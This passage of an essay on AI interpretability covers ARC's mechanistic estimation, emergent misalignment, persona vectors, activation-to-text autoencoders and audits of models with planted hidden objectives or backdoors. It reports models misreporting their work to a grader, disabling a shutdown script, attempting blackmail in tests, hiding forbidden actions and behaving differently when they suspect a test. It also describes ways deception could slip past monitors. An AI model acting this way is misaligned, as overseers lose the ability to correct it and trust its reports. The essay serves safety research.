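Gross and colleagues suggested estimating the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has built its research around this idea. ARC wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model will do something catastrophic, even if no test has produced an example.

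The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three rates separately would take only about 3 million. A proof would have to establish that the conditions are independent, whereas ARC's method presumes independence until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

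ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it uses the word for estimates that never assume untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Someone who relied on the sample would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 outputs as 1 but keeps an average of 0 for the other inputs until researchers find an explanation that covers them. This caution is useful against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

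In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes the goal as breaking a model into pieces that can't conspire. Single neurons don't meet this goal, because parts that are harmless individually can still produce deception together. Each neuron responds to the previous layer in a simple way, but its activity is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own activity on other inputs.

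Winer therefore wants pieces that are independent as well as simple. These pieces are often terms in a calculation rather than physical parts of the network. Errors in independent terms mostly cancel when added, so the estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst combination of errors. Having to allow for it ruined some of Gross and colleagues' proofs.

Winer argues that when the presumption of independence leads to a bad estimate, there must be a structural reason, which researchers could supply to the estimation program as "advice". But he concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

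Under ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of its list of weights. With that explanation, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The explanation might be as unreadable to people as the weights, but only a program would have to use it. If ARC is right, a model could contain too many mechanisms for anyone to study and still have an explanation that a program could use.

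Someone would have to find that explanation, and the finished weights may not be enough to find it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does when run. A network could in principle be just as opaque. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training adds it to the weights. It thinks this would take about as much computation as the training itself.

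### Random networks and small trained ones

ARC has had most success with networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running them on a single input:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve for each number.
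2. Calculate the averages of the first layer's activations and how they vary together.
3. Use these figures to calculate the same things for the next layer, and repeat until the output.

A single neuron that turns negative inputs into zero has an average output of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. An average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deep network the calculation is only approximate, but Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers it beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it did even better on rare events. With the computation needed to draw N samples, it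 sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events that happen only once in 100N samples.

The method depends on the weights being random. It assumes that activations roughly follow bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. In a trained network, a few complicated departures can matter much more. ARC has since opened a contest to improve the estimates for networks with eight hidden layers, but those networks also have random weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

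Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) includes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. One of them has 10 weights and takes two numbers. The researchers divided the possible inputs to this network into regions where the output follows a simple formula, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They used symmetries to shorten a similar analysis of a network with 32 weights, which they think they more or less understand.

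The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach failed for a network with 432 weights that takes ten numbers as input. The researchers could explain 5 of its 16 neurons, including one that stores the largest number seen before the latest one. They used the idea to build a better network by hand. But most of the other neurons were densely connected, and nobody could turn the partial explanation into a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy.

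Many interpretability researchers would consider the explanation of those five neurons a success, so ARC's standard is unusually high. But a guarantee requires something close to that standard, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than six billion times as many weights as those neurons.

ARC also had a setback in December with its conjecture that mechanistic estimates could always do slightly better than sampling, not just match it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. They consider this only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. But they had hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal test that AI systems could work towards, and the counterexample rules out the strongest versions of that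 plan.

### When software checks the proof

A proof's length matters less if people don't have to read it. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, which the agents had to resolve because Lean checks every logical step.

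A proof can therefore be reliable even if it is far too long for anyone to read. This weakens the argument that a large collection of mechanisms is impossible to verify, provided the proof's length grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. Computers might one day manage a proof with one line for each weight of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would be about 65,000 times as long as Axiom's. But software doesn't remove exponential growth. Trying every list of ten numbers from 0 to 63 would mean checking more than 10¹⁸ cases.

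Axiom's agents also had a human proof to follow. Nobody has a proof of any length that a particular language model will never mislead its users, and the claim may well be false.

People also have to state what they want proved. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For the classification, stating the theorem was easier than proving it. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated the theorem in Lean, without proofs, seven years before Axiom's proof. Gross and colleagues could define success in one line, as outputting the largest number.

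"Never mislead a user" has no mathematical definition. ARC would need a function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of its work. The function would have to distinguish an AI that makes the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, from one that manipulates the user into approving of the result.

A second AI system could act as the judge. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers a "catastrophe detector" built from language models. "The detector never raises an alarm" is a precise statement about two sets of weights, so someone could try to prove it. But the guarantee would cover only what the detector recognises, and a cleverer model might find catastrophic outputs that the detector misses.

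The statement must also specify which inputs it covers. Gross and colleagues gave every sequence of four numbers equal probability, but no formula describes the prompts people send to a chatbot. ARC would estimate their distribution from samples. Training selects a model to look good to people, and might select it to fool them, but prompts aren't selected this way, so ARC accepts sampling for them. An estimate based on past prompts could still be wrong once people started using the model for something new.

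## Can a model be checked without understanding all of it?

Companies release models long before anyone can prove much about them, so they look for particular kinds of bad reasoning and hope to catch the important ones. This would be a reasonable plan if the part of a model that determines whether it behaves well were compact, because companies could check that part without understanding the rest, even if the model's abilities came from millions of separate mechanisms.

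### Bad code and bad character

Some of the best evidence that one mechanism can steer a model's behavior across many subjects comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

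When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model stayed well behaved, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misbehavior. One explanation is that GPT-4o already had some representation of a malicious character, and that strengthening this representation was easier than learning a narrow rule about code that fit the examples.

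*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published by OpenAI researchers later that year, supported this explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One feature that had become more active normally responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made such answers rarer. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

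Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, automated the search for such directions. Given a description of a trait, such as "evil", a language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. As in representation engineering, the average difference in the target model's activations between the two sets of instructions gives a direction, the "persona vector" for that trait. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on many datasets and measured how far each dataset shifted the activations along the vector. This shift correlated with how strongly the model's answers showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

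Good dispositions may also depend on a small part of a model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training Claude to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, the small part of its activations that it can put into words. Removing them largely undid the improvement.

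### More than one rudder

Other results from the same research are more mixed. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. OpenAI's researchers found several other features that contributed to the effect. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues showed that a direction taken from one misaligned model could be used to suppress misalignment in versions fine-tuned on different data, which suggests a shared cause. But when they restricted the fine-tuning to nine small additions to the network, two of these mainly affected medical advice, the subject of the training examples.

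Refusal has a similar history. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of each of 13 open models made them comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that could each control refusal, largely independently of one another.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector from two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to attempt blackmail. The first vector might also have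 contained something related to misalignment, and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to uncover, though Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this.

Finding a compact direction also doesn't show what will activate it. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with that phrase. Someone who measured the toxic persona feature only on ordinary prompts could find it inactive and wrongly pass the model as safe. The mechanisms that activate the direction could be spread through the whole network, even if the direction itself is one list of numbers.

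### Translating activations into text

To compute a persona vector, researchers must already know which trait they are worried about. Natural language autoencoders don't require this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation from the residual stream in place of a word and writes a description of it, a few paragraphs long.
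2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their descriptions therefore leave out between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations.

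This score doesn't reward readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, so that they started with a readable style. They later paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

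The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, they referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, somebody had translated a foreign user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

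In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to write a program without macros. It used one and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading the grader, but its written reasoning did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions into activations, and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than the plausibility of a description, but the behaviour was fragile and didn't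 seem to occur in the public version of the model.

### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not make them rarer. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But these findings come from statements that anyone can check against the text, which isn't possible for statements about what the model suspects or intends.

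The researchers therefore tested whether such statements change when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's answers and counted an answer as "test-aware" if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers were test-aware, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

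The method did badly on one evaluation, in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer. The descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model wrote that it might be in one, partly because descriptions taken at 50 positions can easily miss a short remark in an answer of several thousand words. But even descriptions taken right next to such a remark did not mention a test. A monitor that depended on the descriptions would have missed remarks that were plainly visible in the model's answers.

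A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the reasoning a monitor is looking for. This objection is sound if the description is the final evidence, but it matters less if the description only suggests where to look. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and circuit tracing, a separate method, found features for numbers ending in 91 already active while the model read the question.

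This approach also becomes impractical for reading every position in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens (words or word fragments), because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Agents that work for hours produce far more than ten thousand tokens.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can judge an audit more fairly if they know what there is to find. For one such audit, Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. It first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

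An AI agent then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover the motive as well as the strange habits. Agents succeeded even when they could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's training text didn't include the invented documents, but its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned from them.

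This success also had limits. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model revealed particular habits but not the motive. The descriptions did little to help the agents find more habits. When the agents could search the text containing the invented documents, without the distraction of the later training data, a simple search for "reward model" worked so well that the descriptions didn't help.

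The Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is poised to output, gave similar results. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to score well with flawed reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that was disposed to write malicious code. During safety tests of Claude, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

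Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with emergent misalignment, models with backdoors that make them misbehave only after a certain trigger, and models that had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, which fits the idea that training on bad code strengthens an existing character. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking seemed to hide it instead, as Neel Nanda had suspected such methods do.

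In each of these models, researchers had created the secret through extra training on a narrow set of examples. A motive that developed gradually over all of training might leave a less distinct trace, and there would be no earlier version without the motive to compare the neurons against.

### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons: progress towards this had been disappointing, and models had begun to show behaviour, such as deception and awareness of tests, that researchers could study directly. Many existing methods also struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its work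 by whether it succeeds at a measurable task.

Sometimes the simplest way to check a model is to read its written reasoning and change its prompt, without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although the behavior looked like self-preservation. When researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

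The team's picture is fairly close to the view that networks have too many mechanisms to understand. The team describes some readable structure that explains a network's main behaviour, followed by "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thinks nearly all the field's successes have come from the readable part. But the team states that this picture was not the deciding reason for its change of aims, and it doesn't rule out a complete account with more time and money.

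Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking networks into readable components and describing how they interact, and now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that researchers need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

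Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Both laboratories have decided that partial tools will be useful sooner, a decision that depends as much on deadlines as on how networks are organised. Neither has concluded that models are too heterogeneous to understand.

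### What a clean result is worth

Partial tools are much better at finding bad reasoning than at showing that there is none, as Nanda argued in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something definite, but if they find nothing, they may have missed it, and it is unclear how much of a model they would have to understand to be sure. Nanda doesn't expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system.

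A clean result is still some evidence that a model isn't deceptive. Suppose one new model in ten is deceptive, and a tool catches 80% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, the tool would pass 920, made up of the 900 that aren't deceptive and 20 that are. The chance that a model is deceptive therefore falls from 10% to about 2.2% once it has passed, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The 80% figure would also have to come from models that researchers had made deceptive on purpose, and real cases might be harder to catch.

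Nanda proposes combining many imperfect checks. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, set traps for it, train copies of it to be more forthcoming, and inspect its activations. If three checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of deceptive models would get past all three.

However, the checks may not fail independently. Suppose every check misses the same 10% of deceptive models, and each also misses one in nine of the others. Each still misses 20% overall, but now the three together miss 10.1%, and adding more checks of the same kind would hardly help. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders might miss the same models, because both rely on what a model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger. Comparing neurons or searching the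 training data for the trigger would fail for different reasons, so either would add more to a set of checks than a second tool that relies on words.

Developers can also ruin a good check for deception by training against it. If they train a model until the check stops flagging it, they may remove the deception, or they may end up with a model whose deception the check can't detect. To tell which happened, they would have to keep at least one check out of training.

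### The case for a complete account

Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, or would have found those theories if they had worked only on what promised results within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

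A few days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, gave a more practical argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. An innocent explanation and one that is not can predict the same behaviour in every test, and an account of the mechanism could show which is correct. Cammarata is optimistic because, if neurons are already readable, researchers can study a network directly and have AI agents run the experiments. That would remove much of the labour that made a complete account seem infeasible.

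The partial and complete approaches could also be combined to find the hidden trigger. Someone who has found the direction for a malicious character could work backwards from it to everything in the network that can activate it, including the trigger. That could still be a lot of work if the direction is in the J-space, where directions have unusually many connections.
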